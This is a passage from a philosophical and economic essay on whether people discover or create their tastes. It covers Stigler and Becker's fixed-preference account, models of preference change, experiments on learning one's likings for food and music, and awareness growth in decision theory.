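Researchers working on DNA converged on a wrong structure before they found the right one. Pauling and Corey, the Australian chemist Bruce Fraser, and Watson and Crick in their first attempt in 1951 all proposed models with three chains. Earlier, as Stent recounts, most biochemists had believed that DNA was a small molecule containing one of each of its four kinds of unit. These researchers had learned the same chemistry and relied on the same rough measurements, so they tended to make the same mistakes.

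In those cases the scientists missed a fact, but shared training can also produce agreement where there is no fact to miss. Ten students from one conservatory might all end a hymn tune with the same two chords and insist that nothing else sounds right, but students from another musical tradition might disagree. Agreement is also weak evidence when people can see what others have chosen, as listeners could in the Music Lab experiment.

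We can use Bayes' rule to calculate how strongly two people's agreement suggests that there was already a fact for them to find. Suppose we start with a probability of 0.5 that there was such a fact, and that the two would agree with probability 0.9 if there was. If there was not, and they chose independently among ten equally attractive answers, they would agree with probability 0.1. Their agreement then raises the probability of a prior fact from 0.5 to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9. But if the same teacher trained them both, they might agree with probability 0.8 even without a fact, and their agreement would raise the probability only to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8), or about 0.53.

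A lack of agreement can be just as uninformative. Chargaff pointed out that the discovery of the nucleic acids, the family that includes DNA, had one man, one place and one date. Friedrich Miescher discovered them in 1869, and nobody infers from this that he made them up. Similarly, a fox can cross a garden at night even if only one person ever knows about it. Other people cannot look directly at what someone prefers, so a preference could easily be a fact that only one person ever finds.

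The different routes by which one person might come to love the sea cannot fully make up for the lack of a second person searching, because the routes are less independent than they look. Sailing, painting and working in the docks would each put her beside the water most days for a year, and that may be enough to make almost anyone fond of it. If most other people who took these routes came away indifferent, her coming to love the sea would be better evidence of something already in her.

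## A listener who comes to love music: explaining new tastes by fixed preferences

People who hear a lot of good music often grow fond of it. Economists usually assume that each additional unit of a good is worth less to a person than the one before. The economist Alfred Marshall took this rule to apply only while a person's character and tastes stay the same. He thought the music lover's tastes change with listening, so he did not count this case as an exception.

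Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, denied that the listener's tastes change at all. On their account, someone who seems to acquire a new taste has only found a new way to satisfy an old one. Their title means "there is no disputing about tastes." They suggested that nobody argues about tastes for the same reason that nobody argues about the Rocky Mountains: both will be there next year and are the same for everyone. The phrase is more often taken as advice to stop arguing once a disagreement turns out to be one of taste.

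### Music as something the listener produces

In ordinary consumer theory, people want the goods they buy, such as concert tickets. In Stigler and Becker's theory, people want things that they produce for themselves out of goods, time and skill. One of these is music appreciation. A ticket and a free evening are ingredients of it, much as flour and an oven are ingredients of bread. The listener's utility is

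U = U(M, Z),

where M is the amount of music appreciation she produces and Z is everything else she wants. M depends in turn on the time t she gives to music and on her skill S, which Stigler and Becker call music capital:

M = M(t, S)

Her skill grows with her education and her past appreciation of music, and the more skill she has, the more she gets out of an hour of listening. The function U stays the same as her skill grows.

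Suppose a woman has one free hour every evening, which she spends either reading or listening to music. An hour of reading always yields 1 unit of what she wants. Her first hour of music yields 0.5, and every hour she has heard adds 0.1 to the yield of the next. She cares equally about a unit from either source, and she does not care less about a unit because it comes later. (Stigler and Becker think that fixed preferences, applied consistently, rule out caring less about the future.) After n hours of music, her total is

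0.5n + 0.1 × n(n − 1) ÷ 2.

This equals n, the total from the same number of hours of reading, when n is 11.

| Evening | Yield of that hour of music | Total from music so far | Total from reading instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.8 | 3 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 4.5 | 6 |
| 7 | 1.1 | 5.6 | 7 |
| 11 | 1.5 | 11 | 11 |
| 12 | 1.6 | 12.6 | 12 |

A unit of music appreciation takes the listener two hours on the first evening, one hour on the sixth and forty minutes on the eleventh. Stigler and Becker call this kind of cost a *shadow price*, because no seller charges it. She listens more as the price falls, just as she might eat more strawberries when they are cheaper. Her utility function stays the same, though a friend who knew her as a reader and met her again as a concertgoer would say that her tastes had changed.

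She might also never start. If she only compares tonight's music with tonight's book, the book wins by 1 to 0.5, and it will win again tomorrow. Music is worth taking up only if she looks ahead and has at least twelve evenings to fill. Stigler and Becker build this into the shadow price of appreciation:

price = w ÷ MP − A

Here w is what an hour is worth to her, MP is the extra appreciation one more hour would produce now, and A is the value of the time that today's listening will save her later. A shrinks towards zero near the end of life, so an old person has less reason to take up music than a young one with the same tastes. Stigler and Becker use the effect of education on skill to explain why educated people listen to more "good" music, which they define as the music that educated people like.

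### Growth of skill and growth of information

The woman learns to listen as people learn to ride a bicycle, by acquiring a skill rather than by revising beliefs on evidence. Suppose a friend shows her the table before the first evening and she believes every figure in it. She then knows everything she could have learned from eleven evenings about the yield of music, but her first hour will still yield only 0.5 because she doesn't yet have the skill.

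Bayesian updating also has a property that growth of skill lacks. Someone who updates by Bayes' rule cannot expect her estimate of a fixed quantity to move in a particular direction. If she were certain that next week's evidence would convince her that a pianist is excellent, she should be convinced already. But the woman can be certain that an hour of music will be worth 1.5 to her on the eleventh evening and still be right to value tonight's hour at 0.5. The listening changes the quantity that she is estimating. (A real listener may also be unsure what her own tastes are, as people are when they try an unfamiliar food, and then some of what happens to her is learning after all.)

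On this account, the listener made her preference for an evening of music over one with a book, since it arose as her skill grew. Only her preference for music appreciation was already there to be found. It is much less clear whether she had that preference to begin with. A teenager who has never heard a string quartet may want pleasure, or company, or something to be absorbed in, and quartets may turn out to provide it. The more broadly we describe what she wanted, the more likely it is that she always wanted it, and the less it explains why she came to love quartets and not chess. Stigler and Becker acknowledge this gap when they write that they would welcome an explanation of why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart.

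### Heroin and bustles

Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction by reversing the effect that past consumption has for music. The user wants euphoria, and each use of heroin reduces his capacity to produce it later, so the price of euphoria rises. Suppose a dose at first gives him 10 units of euphoria and later only 5. If his demand is *inelastic*, meaning that he cuts back only a little when the price rises, he might settle for 8 units. He then needs 1.6 doses instead of one. He takes more heroin and gets less euphoria, but on this account he has not acquired a new craving. Stigler and Becker infer that a tax on heroin would reduce an addict's use only slightly, while a tax on a beneficial addiction such as music would have a relatively large effect.

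Fixed preferences could explain why an addict uses more heroin over time, but that does not show that he has no new craving, because a theory in which the drug creates one could explain the same purchases. Heroin acts on the brain, and if preferences are mental states that depend on the brain, it would be surprising if years of heroin use changed none of them.

Stigler and Becker's treatment of fashion is more persuasive. Hardly anyone now buys a bustle, the frame that women once wore to hold out the back of a skirt. They suggest that buyers of fashionable things want social distinction, which they get by adopting early what other people will soon approve of. Once everyone has a bustle, it no longer provides distinction, so people stop buying bustles even though they want distinction as much as ever. This also explains why there are fashions in clothes but not in car pistons, which nobody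 sees, and more fashion in furniture than in houses, which last too long. Someone who just said that tastes in skirts had changed might never have noticed this pattern.

### Three models of a change of mind

In *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, Bradley (2009) examined how much behaviour we can explain by assuming that people maximise expected utility and have fixed, universal tastes. He compared three models, each allowing more to change than the one before.

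A simplified example shows how they differ. A woman is deciding whether to go to a piano recital and thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the pianist is good. She gives herself a 0.8 chance of enjoying a good pianist and a 0.2 chance of enjoying a poor one, so her overall chance of enjoying the recital is 0.5. A recital she enjoys has a utility of 10, one she does not enjoy has 0, and an evening at home has 6. The recital's expected utility is 5, so she stays at home. Each row of the table gives a different change that would make her go.

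| Model | What happens to her | Expected utility of the recital | What the model holds fixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classical conditioning | She learns for certain that the pianist is good | 8 | Prior beliefs and fundamental desires |
| Jeffrey conditioning | She thinks again, and gives herself a 0.5 chance of enjoying even a poor pianist | 6.5 | Fundamental desires |
| Generalised conditioning | A recital she enjoys comes to have a utility of 14 | 7 | None of these |

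The Bayesian updating that explained the change of preference between the lottery tickets is called classical conditioning. Jeffrey conditioning, devised by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, also covers evidence that makes nothing certain. If the woman heard some playing through a wall and raised her estimate of the chance that the pianist is good to 0.8, her chance of enjoying the recital would be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and she would go. Bradley's *Radical probabilism and Bayesian conditioning* extends the method to cases like the one in the table, where a person changes her mind about how likely one thing is given another. He argues that such a change need not result from learning any fact. So a person's preferences can change without her learning anything, even when her fundamental desires stay fixed, because she may have revised a belief without any evidence.

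Generalised conditioning lets fundamental desires change as well. It specifies how the woman's other preferences should adjust once the value she places on an enjoyable recital rises from 10 to 14, but it doesn't explain the rise. Grüne-Yanoff (2011), in *Preference change and conservatism*, describes both Bradley's model and its main rival as ways of keeping a person's preferences consistent when some of them change. He also criticises Bradley's model as unrealistic and thinks it omits an important way that preferences change.

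A defender of fixed preferences can explain away the change in the last row much as they could the bereaved person's new wish to stay at home. Perhaps the woman always assigned a utility of 10 to enjoying a recital at age twenty and 14 to enjoying one at age forty, and only her belief about her age has changed.

### Describing the options more finely

Franz Dietrich and Christian List, who study rational choice, discuss this strategy in *Where do preferences come from?* (2012). The theorist first describes the options in enough detail that a single fixed ranking covers every circumstance in which the person wants something different. The theorist then treats each apparent change of preference as the person discovering which circumstance she is in.

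Dietrich and List object that this requires the person to have beliefs and preferences about all the finely described options from the start. Suppose a listener ranks five pieces of music, which gives her 10 pairs to compare. Suppose also that her ranking might depend on ten circumstances, such as whether she has had lessons, is in love or has recently lost a parent. Each circumstance can hold or not, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the five pieces become 5,120 options. These make more than thirteen million pairs. To keep the theory of preferences simple, the theorist has to assume that the listener's mind is implausibly complicated, with a preference about every pair before she had even thought of most of the circumstances.

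Some changes are especially hard to treat as learning. In *A Model of Non-Informational Preference Change* (2011), Dietrich and List describe a poor person who gradually becomes rich, stops caring about how her options affect poverty, and starts to focus heavily on luxury. She still knows everything she knew about poverty. Bayesian updating can explain how she learns new facts, but not why a fact she still knows no longer affects her choices. A theorist could say she has learned that she is rich, but would then have to assume that when she was poor she had already settled what to care about if she became rich.

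Their other examples include a businessman who survives a plane crash and devotes his life to charity, and a racist who gives up his racism after befriending a new neighbour of another race. The second example seems less clear than they suggest. The racist may well have held false beliefs about people of the neighbour's race, and friendship is a good way to correct them. But he could correct them all and still dislike his neighbour, so if his dislike also disappears, the new information probably isn't the whole explanation.

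### When different properties begin to matter

Dietrich and List propose that each option has many properties, only some of which motivate a person at a given time. Someone may know how acidic different wines are but choose between them only by colour, sweetness and price. If she starts to care about acidity, her preferences between wines can change even though her beliefs about them stay the same.

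They impose two conditions. If two options are alike in every property that currently motivates the person, she is indifferent between them. And if a further property starts to motivate her and this changes her preference between two options, those options must differ in that property. (This is a simple version of the second condition, and slightly stronger than they need.) They prove that, as long as at least three properties are capable of moving her, her preferences meet the conditions exactly when we can represent them by a sum:

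u(x) = the sum of v_j(x_j) over every property j that currently motivates her

Here x_j is what option x is like in respect of property j, and v_j is the value she puts on being like that.

Suppose a listener compares a dance tune with a fugue, a piece in which several voices take up the same theme in turn. For rhythm, the tune is worth 6 to her and the fugue 2. For the way the voices interweave, the tune is worth 1 and the fugue 7. While only rhythm moves her, she prefers the tune by 6 to 2. Once the interweaving moves her too, adding the values gives the fugue 9 and the tune 7, so she prefers the fugue.

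Stigler and Becker would say that this listener always wanted what the fugue offers but lacked the skill to get it. Dietrich and List would say that she may have heard the interweaving voices all along without caring about them. One way to test these explanations is to ask whether she could hum the second voice before she liked the piece. If she couldn't, she was missing a skill, but if she could hum it perfectly and still found the piece dull, better hearing is a poor explanation of why she now loves it.

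Dietrich and List still hold the values v_j fixed. In their model, even when only rhythm moved the listener, it was already true that interweaving voices would be worth 7 to her if they came to matter. They say that people are typically unaware of the rankings they would have if other properties moved them. Such a ranking is not yet a state of wanting anything, so it is not a preference she had all along and later found. The inland child who would love the sea on sight is in much the same position. Their model also leaves open why a property begins to matter, so it is compatible with the listener having made the new preference and with her having recognised something about herself.

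### Rules for changing one's preferences

This sort of theory lets any property start or stop mattering at any time, but it can't explain every series of choices. *Revealed Deliberate Preference Change* (Boissonnet, Ghersengorin and Gleyze, 2022) sets out conditions that a series of choices can break. In its example, an employer compares job applicants by education, experience and gender. If two applicants differ only in gender and she ranks one above the other, gender is relevant to her choices, whether or not she realises it.

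Their first condition is that she changes her preferences only by making some attribute relevant or irrelevant, and that she does so in every comparison. If she stops counting gender, she has to stop counting it for every pair of applicants. If two applicants now have the same relevant attributes as another pair had last year, she must rank them in the same order as that pair.

The second condition prevents her from going back and forth. Suppose that one year she stops counting gender and starts counting experience, while education remains irrelevant. She could have chosen any combination of gender and experience, so she may not adopt a different one later unless she has also changed her mind about education.

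Boissonnet and his co-authors prove that a series of preferences satisfies both conditions exactly when two fixed rankings can explain it. One ranks combinations of attributes. The other, a *meta-preference*, ranks the employer's possible preferences. At each stage she adopts the highest-ranked preferences she can reach by reconsidering the attributes she is then aware of. An employer who discriminated in alternate years while nothing else changed would violate the second condition, so observers could discover that the theory did not describe her.

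In one version of the theory, where people pick the preferences that suit their own interests, the order in which they consider things can matter a great deal. Suppose two voters start out with identical preferences, but one learns that a politician is corrupt before learning his party, and the other learns it afterwards. The second voter may already like the politician because of his party and decide to ignore the corruption, so the two can end up with opposite views. The same could happen to two listeners who hear the same music in a different order. Even if they ended up disagreeing, something about their tastes could still have been settled beforehand, since on this theory they could have started with the same two rankings.

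### Whether changed tastes explain too easily

Stigler and Becker thought that economists appeal to changed tastes when they can't find another explanation. "Her tastes changed" explains why a woman started going to concerts, but would explain just as well why she stopped. An explanation based on prices and skills is easier to test. If old people with few years left to enjoy it were as likely as young people to take up a difficult kind of music, that would count against their account. They claimed that nobody had ever helped explain any significant behaviour by assuming that tastes differ or change.

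Bradley answers that the assumptions about hidden beliefs needed to keep tastes fixed may be just as ad hoc, and no better supported by evidence. The same could be said of hidden stocks of skill. Stigler and Becker suggest testing whether an addiction is beneficial or harmful by measuring how strongly people respond to price changes, but this does not measure a heroin user's capacity for euphoria, let alone show that his desire for it has stayed the same. Stigler and Becker's complaint was also stronger in 1977, when there were few rigorous theories of changing preferences to compare with their own. Even so, economists have been slow to study changing preferences, and *What to Do about Preference Change?* (Hargreaves Heap, 2024) still describes the subject as largely ignored.

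Stigler and Becker's position is sensible as advice about research. Anyone explaining why a person now goes to concerts should look for changes in her skill, free time and information before deciding that she wants something new. They made a similar claim themselves, saying that the choice between assuming fixed tastes and assuming changing ones should depend on which assumption is more useful. But a useful assumption can be false, and we can't infer from its usefulness what she wanted before she heard any music.

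A theorist can nearly always build a model with fixed preferences by adding dates to the descriptions of the options. If a woman chose books over music in 2020 and music over books in 2025, we can say that she has always ranked books-in-2020 above music-in-2020, and music-in-2025 above books-in-2025. The model fits her choices, but this is no evidence that her preferences were fixed, because it would fit equally well if a hypnotist had given her a love of music in 2023.

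A model gains more support when its risky predictions come true, but that support may not extend to all of its claims. Suppose people who learn to follow the separate voices in a fugue come to like fugues sooner than others do. This would support Stigler and Becker's claim that skill matters, but it would not show that these people had wanted musical appreciation all along, because we would expect the same result if the training gave them a new desire.

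To show that the listener found her love of music rather than made it, we would need evidence from before she loved music. For example, she might have sought out complicated rhythms in the street, or loved novels with several interweaving plots, for the same reason that she later loved fugues. Agnes Callard's music student, who wants to love music before she does, at least has an earlier desire, though wanting to love music is not the same as loving it.

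## Trying an unfamiliar food: learning one's own preferences from experience

Someone who tries an unfamiliar vegetable usually knows within seconds whether she likes it, whereas learning to enjoy string quartets may take months of practice. She has had no time to acquire a skill, so if she likes the vegetable, it is natural to say that she liked it all along and has only just found out. Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2017), in *Preference Discovery*, report that one of them had never eaten celeriac, a root vegetable, and expected not to like it, but liked it very much when she tried it.

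Several economists have built theories on the idea that a person has a fixed liking for each food but does not know how strong it is, so she has to estimate it by eating the food.

### Estimating one's own liking

In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon remarked that an organism doesn't know how well it likes cheese until it has eaten some. Twenty years later Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot developed this idea into a theory of *adaptive utility*. In their theory, a chooser can be uncertain about her own utilities, which decision theorists normally assume she knows, as well as about the world. After a meal, she compares the utility she expected with the utility she got, and uses any difference to revise her expectations by Bayes' rule.

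Houlding (2008), in *Sequential Decision Making with Adaptive Utility*, observes that the theory had received little attention since. He argues that anyone who accepts the standard axioms of utility should choose the act with the highest expected adaptive utility. To calculate it, she works out the act's expected utility under each hypothesis about what she likes, and weights the results by how probable she thinks each hypothesis is:

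EAU(act) = P(hypothesis 1) × EU(act if hypothesis 1 is true) + P(hypothesis 2) × EU(act if hypothesis 2 is true) + …

Suppose a woman who has never had celeriac soup expects her liking for it to be 4, with a variance of 4. (Variance measures her uncertainty. Here it means that she sees roughly a two-in-three chance that her liking is between 2 and 6.) One bowl is an unreliable guide, because the cook may be having a bad day or she may have a cold, so each tasting has a noise variance of 4. If both kinds of uncertainty follow the normal distribution, Bayes' rule reduces to

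new estimate = old estimate + K × (tasting − old estimate),

where K is the variance of the old estimate divided by the sum of that variance and the noise variance.

Her first bowl gives her 8. K is 4 ÷ (4 + 4), or one half, so her estimate rises from 4 to 6. Lentil soup, which she knows well, is worth 5 to her, so she now prefers celeriac. Like the preference for the winning lottery ticket, this new preference is derived. It follows from her unchanged desire to eat the soup she would enjoy more.

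Before her first bowl, though, she expected 4 units of enjoyment from celeriac soup and 5 from lentil, so if she had thought only about that evening she would have ordered lentil. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes early exploration as an investment in information. Trying celeriac meant giving up an expected 1 unit of enjoyment that evening. There was about a 24% chance that the bowl would give her more than 6, which would raise her estimate above 5 and lead her to switch. Averaged over all possible outcomes, being able to switch would add about 0.2 units at each later meal. If she planned to try celeriac once and then stick with whichever soup looked better, the expected gain would outweigh the expected loss as long as she had at least six more meals to choose.

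### The same choices without any learning

Now suppose that each bowl changes how much the woman likes the soup, rather than her estimate of how much she likes it. Her liking starts at 4 and moves halfway towards the enjoyment she gets from each bowl. After one bowl that gives her 8, her liking is 6 and she prefers celeriac to lentils, exactly as before, but in this case eating the soup has created the preference.

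| Bowls so far, each giving 8 | Estimate of a fixed liking | Liking that moves halfway each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6.67 | 7 |
| 3 | 7 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 7.75 |

The two models begin to differ at the second bowl. The learner is more certain by then (the variance of her estimate has fallen to 2), so K is 2 ÷ (2 + 4), or one third, and she closes a third of the gap, while the habit still closes half.

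But a habit need not work like this. If the first bowl closed half of the gap, the second a third and the third a quarter, the liking would match the estimate exactly after any series of bowls, good or bad. Someone who knew only what the woman had eaten and what she ordered next could not tell whether she had found her preference or made it. One advantage of the learning model is that its shrinking steps follow from Bayes' rule, whereas a habit theorist has to assume them. But habits could plausibly form quickly at first and then more slowly.

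Telling her something new about the soup might give better evidence than serving her more of it. Suppose that after her first bowl the cook admits he added a lot of cream and sugar, which he won't do again. If she was estimating how much she likes plain celeriac soup, she should discard the 8 and go back to about 4. If the bowl gave her a taste for celeriac, we would expect some of that taste to remain. The test is imperfect because people often keep an estimate after the evidence for it has been discredited.

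### Choices that settle down with practice

In 1996 the economist Charles Plott proposed that people have stable preferences but may not know them until they have experience choosing and living with the results, an idea known as the *discovered preference hypothesis*. On this view, someone who chooses erratically in an experiment may have settled preferences but be new to the task.

Delaney and his co-authors mention some suggestive evidence. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2006) studied the Allais paradox, a common pattern of choices between gambles that is inconsistent with maximising expected utility. Repeating the choices made the pattern less common only when people also got feedback. Repetition also often shrinks the gap between what people will pay for something and what they demand for giving it up.

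This is weak evidence that anyone found out what they liked. Economists distinguish learning about one's own tastes from learning how a situation works, and someone who bids more sensibly in her tenth auction may just have learned the rules. In one of the experiments, people came to bid what an item was worth to them, but the experimenters had set that worth, so people were learning how to bid rather than what they liked.

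### How someone can stay wrong for life

Delaney and colleagues turned Plott's hypothesis into a formal theory. Their imaginary consumer, Alice, has a complete, consistent and unchanging ranking of all goods. She does not know this ranking, so she guesses how much she would like each good and chooses the one that her current guesses rank highest. Once she has tried a good often enough, she knows exactly how much she likes it. In the simplest version of the theory, she never forgets what she has learned, and she learns nothing about one food from eating another.

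Let W be the set of foods Alice actually dislikes, and W⁰ the set of foods she thinks she dislikes at the start. She never chooses anything in W⁰, so she never learns about it. Any other food will sooner or later be the only one on offer, and she will eat it, so given enough time she is certain to learn how much she likes it. Delaney and his co-authors prove that her mistakes will eventually stop making her worse off if and only if everything in W⁰ is also in W, which means that she was right about every food she rejected without trying it.

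In their example, Alice expects to like apples best and oranges second, and thinks bananas and all meats are repugnant. In fact she would like bananas best and oranges second, and would hate apples and meat. She bites into an apple, spits it out and never eats another. She then eats oranges whenever she can and never tries a banana. An economist who studied her shopping would see consistent choices and might wrongly conclude that she was getting what she liked most.

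This also makes people too pessimistic, on average, about things they have not tried. If Alice overrates a food, she tries it and corrects her mistake, but if she underrates one badly enough, she avoids it and the mistake remains. So after many years, the foods she has never tried will tend to be better than she thinks.

Alice does better if she realises that her guesses may be wrong, since she may then try some foods she expects to dislike, as the woman with the celeriac soup did. But she has less reason to experiment when she has fewer meals left. Generalising from one food to another can help or hurt her. If she likes plantains, she might try a banana, but if she dislikes them and doesn't realise that bananas are much sweeter, she may never try one.

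In a later paper, also titled *Preference Discovery*, Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019) ran an online experiment with 646 participants to see how often people would make such mistakes. In each of 10 or 20 rounds, participants spent a small budget on bread, which was always worth 65 points, or on imaginary fruits. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80 points, but participants at first saw only a guess that could be wrong by up to 25 points (49 for some participants). A single purchase revealed a fruit's true value. Participants earned a dollar for every 1,000 points.

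Participants learned the values of most but not all fruits. They bought fewer new fruits as the rounds went by, and their losses from ignorance fell at first, then levelled off above zero. They also became too pessimistic about the fruits they had not tried. Noisier guesses made people less likely to try valuable fruits and more likely to try poor ones.

The experiment supports the theory's account of how people stay wrong about what they like. Neither the experiment nor the theory can show that people have fixed likings to discover, because the experimenters had assigned a value to every fruit and the theory assumes as an axiom that Alice's true preferences never change.

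### Fifty minutes of music

Lévy-Garboua, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning by consuming in the lab*, studied people's own tastes rather than tastes assigned to them. They had 140 people, mostly university students, each choose a style of music 50 times. Of these, 68 chose among pop/rock, classical, rap/R&B and jazz/blues, and the other 72 chose among traditional music from Africa, America, Europe and Asia. After each choice, participants heard one minute of an unknown piece in that style and rated it on a ten-point scale. To encourage honest ratings, the researchers gave each participant a recording of ten tracks they had heard, favouring those they had rated highly.

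The researchers' model resembles the one for celeriac soup, with two additions. One is satiation, since people may tire of a style. A participant's enjoyment of a piece is

enjoyment = taste + α ÷ (1 + n),

where n is how many times she has chosen the style so far and α is how much of her enjoyment wears off with repetition. Her taste varies from piece to piece around a fixed average, which she estimates by Bayesian updating. The other addition is exploration: she sometimes picks a style at random instead of the one she expects to enjoy most, and does so less often as time goes on.

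| | Familiar styles | Unfamiliar styles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choices that departed from the style with the highest predicted enjoyment | 44.7% | 61.5% |
| Average rating in rounds 1–12 | 5.66 | 5.07 |
| Average rating in rounds 26–50 | 5.47 | 4.72 |
| Average rating by people who explored a lot early on | 5.68 | 4.87 |
| Average rating by people who explored little early on | 5.43 | 4.87 |

Participants tried many styles in the first dozen rounds and then concentrated on fewer. Those who heard familiar styles had expected to like classical music and jazz least, but ended up liking them almost as much as pop. Early exploration was associated with higher enjoyment only in this group. Among those who heard unfamiliar styles, people who explored a lot spent more time on music they disliked, while people who explored little grew tired of the styles they liked.

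Over the 50 rounds, participants' estimated expectations moved much closer to their estimated tastes. The average gap fell from 1.88 to 0.50 points for pop/rock and from 2.28 to 0.43 for African music. This is limited evidence that people were finding out what they like, because the researchers estimated both the final expectations and the underlying tastes from the same ratings. Someone's running average will usually end up near her overall average, even if her taste changed along the way. The researchers also compared six versions of their model, but these differed in how people explored. Listening did not give anyone a new taste in any version, so the comparison could not show whether people found their tastes or made them.

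The fall in ratings counts against the idea that liking grew with every minute of listening. But satiation could hide a growing taste, and fifty minutes may be too short for a taste to develop.

Research Features, a magazine that summarises academic work, describes another experiment from the same project that is harder to explain on the learning view. Ninth-graders listened to jazz, blues and classical music, some after seeing ratings from students a year older. Those who saw low ratings gave above-average ratings, and those who saw high ratings gave below-average ones. Either they enjoyed the music more when it set them apart from the older students, or they misreported their enjoyment. In both cases, their ratings were not just noisy measurements of a fixed taste for music.

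### Mixed dishes

People rarely eat one ingredient at a time, and this can stop them from learning what they like even if they try everything. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried*, model a consumer who experiences goods in bundles and has to work out how much each one contributed to her enjoyment. She estimates her tastes by the statistical method of least squares, which in this model gives the same answers as Bayesian updating.

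Suppose a man expects noodles to be worth 6 to him and a chilli sauce to be worth 2, when each is really worth 5. He is as uncertain about each as the woman was about celeriac, and he always eats the two together. He expects 8 from the first bowl and gets 10. Since he can't tell which ingredient made the bowl better than he expected, he raises both estimates by a third of the surprise, to 6.67 and 2.67. He was already overrating the noodles and now overrates them more. After many bowls his estimates settle at 7 and 3. He then expects 10 from each bowl and gets 10, so he has no reason to correct either estimate until he eats a plate of noodles without the sauce.

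Della Lena and his co-authors prove that a consumer is sure to learn her tastes in the long run only if her experiences keep varying enough to provide new information about every good and every combination of goods. *Her total expected squared error* after t experiences of n goods, when bundles are all of a standard size, is at least

σ² × n² ÷ t,

where σ² is the noise variance. She reaches this minimum by having one good at a time and each equally often. With four foods and a noise variance of 4, she would need 64 meals to bring the total down to 1.

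A seller who knows what a customer gets wrong about her own tastes can choose bundles in which her mistakes cancel out, so that she never notices them. A seller who doesn't know this can still slow her learning by offering the combinations she has already had most often, much as recommendation systems do when they promote what is already popular. But sellers can also gain from helping customers learn. Many people bought Microsoft Office for its word processor, and may have learned that they had underrated the spreadsheet because it came in the same package. The model also produces shifting and inconsistent evaluations, which some psychologists take as a sign that people construct their preferences as they choose.

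### What there was to know before the first bite

We can't tell from the equations what the woman with the celeriac soup was estimating. Della Lena and colleagues point out that the fixed values in their model could be either a consumer's tastes or the objective qualities of the goods. A diner could use the same formula to estimate how good a restaurant is. So we still need to ask what her liking for celeriac was before she had eaten any.

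Before the woman tried celeriac soup, she wanted lentil soup more. She could also have had a hidden ranking with celeriac on top, which is how Delaney and his co-authors describe Alice, but this is hard to believe of a real person. If she did, it made no difference to what she ordered, expected or felt.

It is more plausible that the woman already had a disposition to enjoy celeriac. A glass is fragile before anyone drops it because of its structure. Likewise, before she tried celeriac, her tongue, nose and brain were such that she would enjoy it. She could have been wrong about this all her life, and finding it out is learning in the full sense. She discovered that she would enjoy celeriac, but her preference for ordering it is new. It follows from this discovery together with her old wish to eat what she enjoys.

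A person can like how a food tastes and still prefer not to eat it. A vegetarian who eats bacon by accident and finds it delicious has learned something about her palate, but she may still prefer never to eat it again because she cares more about animals than about how her food tastes. Tasting bacon again, however many times, would not show that she was wrong to care more about animals.

A disposition may also be too complicated to sum up in one number. If someone's enjoyment of celeriac soup would be 8 in winter and 4 in summer, her average enjoyment depends on when she eats it. If she eats it only in January, she will rate her liking at 8. Still, there was already a fact about how much she would enjoy it in each season before she tried it.

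The learning view faces a more serious difficulty when eating a food changes the palate. Many people dislike their first cup of coffee and love it after twenty. Before the first cup, they were disposed both to dislike coffee and to come to like it if they kept drinking it. Delaney and his co-authors suggest that parents who make a child try a food three times may be helping her discover that she likes it, but they may instead be helping her acquire the liking. If being able to acquire a taste counted as already having it, anyone who could become addicted to heroin would already like heroin. The learning view is therefore most convincing when one or two bites are enough to show whether someone likes a food, because so little eating is unlikely to have changed their palate.

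## Liking a style of music that nobody had yet imagined

The woman who tried celeriac soup could guess beforehand how much she would like it, then correct her guess after eating some. Now suppose that a woman who is twenty in 1880, and goes to a concert every week, hears a jazz record when she is sixty and loves it. Jazz developed in New Orleans around 1900, and the first jazz records came out in 1917. In 1880 she had no guess about jazz that she could later correct, because nobody had thought of it yet.

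### A list with something missing

Bayesian updating moves probability between hypotheses a person already has. Suppose that in 1880 someone gives a probability of 0.6 that a concert will be romantic music and 0.4 that it will be folk music. Seeing a grand piano on the poster might change these to 0.9 and 0.1, but whatever she sees, the two will still add up to 1, leaving no probability for a third style. Adding jazz with a probability of zero would not help, because Bayes' rule updates a probability by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero.

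She needs *awareness growth*, which means coming to consider a possibility that she had not assigned a probability or included in her preferences. In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson (2021) count someone as aware of a possibility if she could take it into account in a decision without first gathering evidence or thinking further. They therefore group a person who lacks a concept with one who has it but overlooks it, because the possibility plays no part in either person's decision.

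They distinguish two ways for awareness to grow. In their example, a tenant wondering whether to buy a flat has considered only whether her rent will go up. If it occurs to her that the landlord might sell, she adds a possibility that excludes the others, which is *expansion*. If she then realises that interest rates might change, she splits possibilities she already had into finer ones, which is *refinement*.

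Awareness growth is the closest thing in decision theory to creative novelty. A composer cannot aim at a sonata she has not thought of yet, and for the same reason she cannot give it a probability. Similarly, jazz was not on the concertgoer's list of possible styles, and evidence about which of the listed styles she would hear could not have added it. If every possible style had been on her list from the start, she would have learned from the record only which of them she was hearing.

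### "Something else"

One repair is to add a *catch-all* hypothesis, "something else", to every list. She might give romantic music 0.54, folk music 0.36 and something else 0.1. When she first hears of jazz, she divides the 0.1 between jazz and whatever else she may be missing, so every expansion becomes a refinement. But Bayes' rule requires her to judge how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and "something else" makes no definite prediction. If she hears a trumpet and drums through the wall, she can't work out how probable those sounds would be if the music were "something else".

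Steele and Stefánsson's more basic objection is that to understand "all the other ways the world might be", she would have to grasp every possibility, including those she cannot describe. A theorist who knows about jazz could add the catch-all for her and give it a probability of zero, but this would describe her from a better-informed person's point of view rather than as she herself reasons. The philosopher Chloé de Canson is more favourable to catch-alls and argues that a rational person would always be open to having missed something. That may be so, but many people never suspect that their list is incomplete, and a theory of how people should change their minds has to cover them too.

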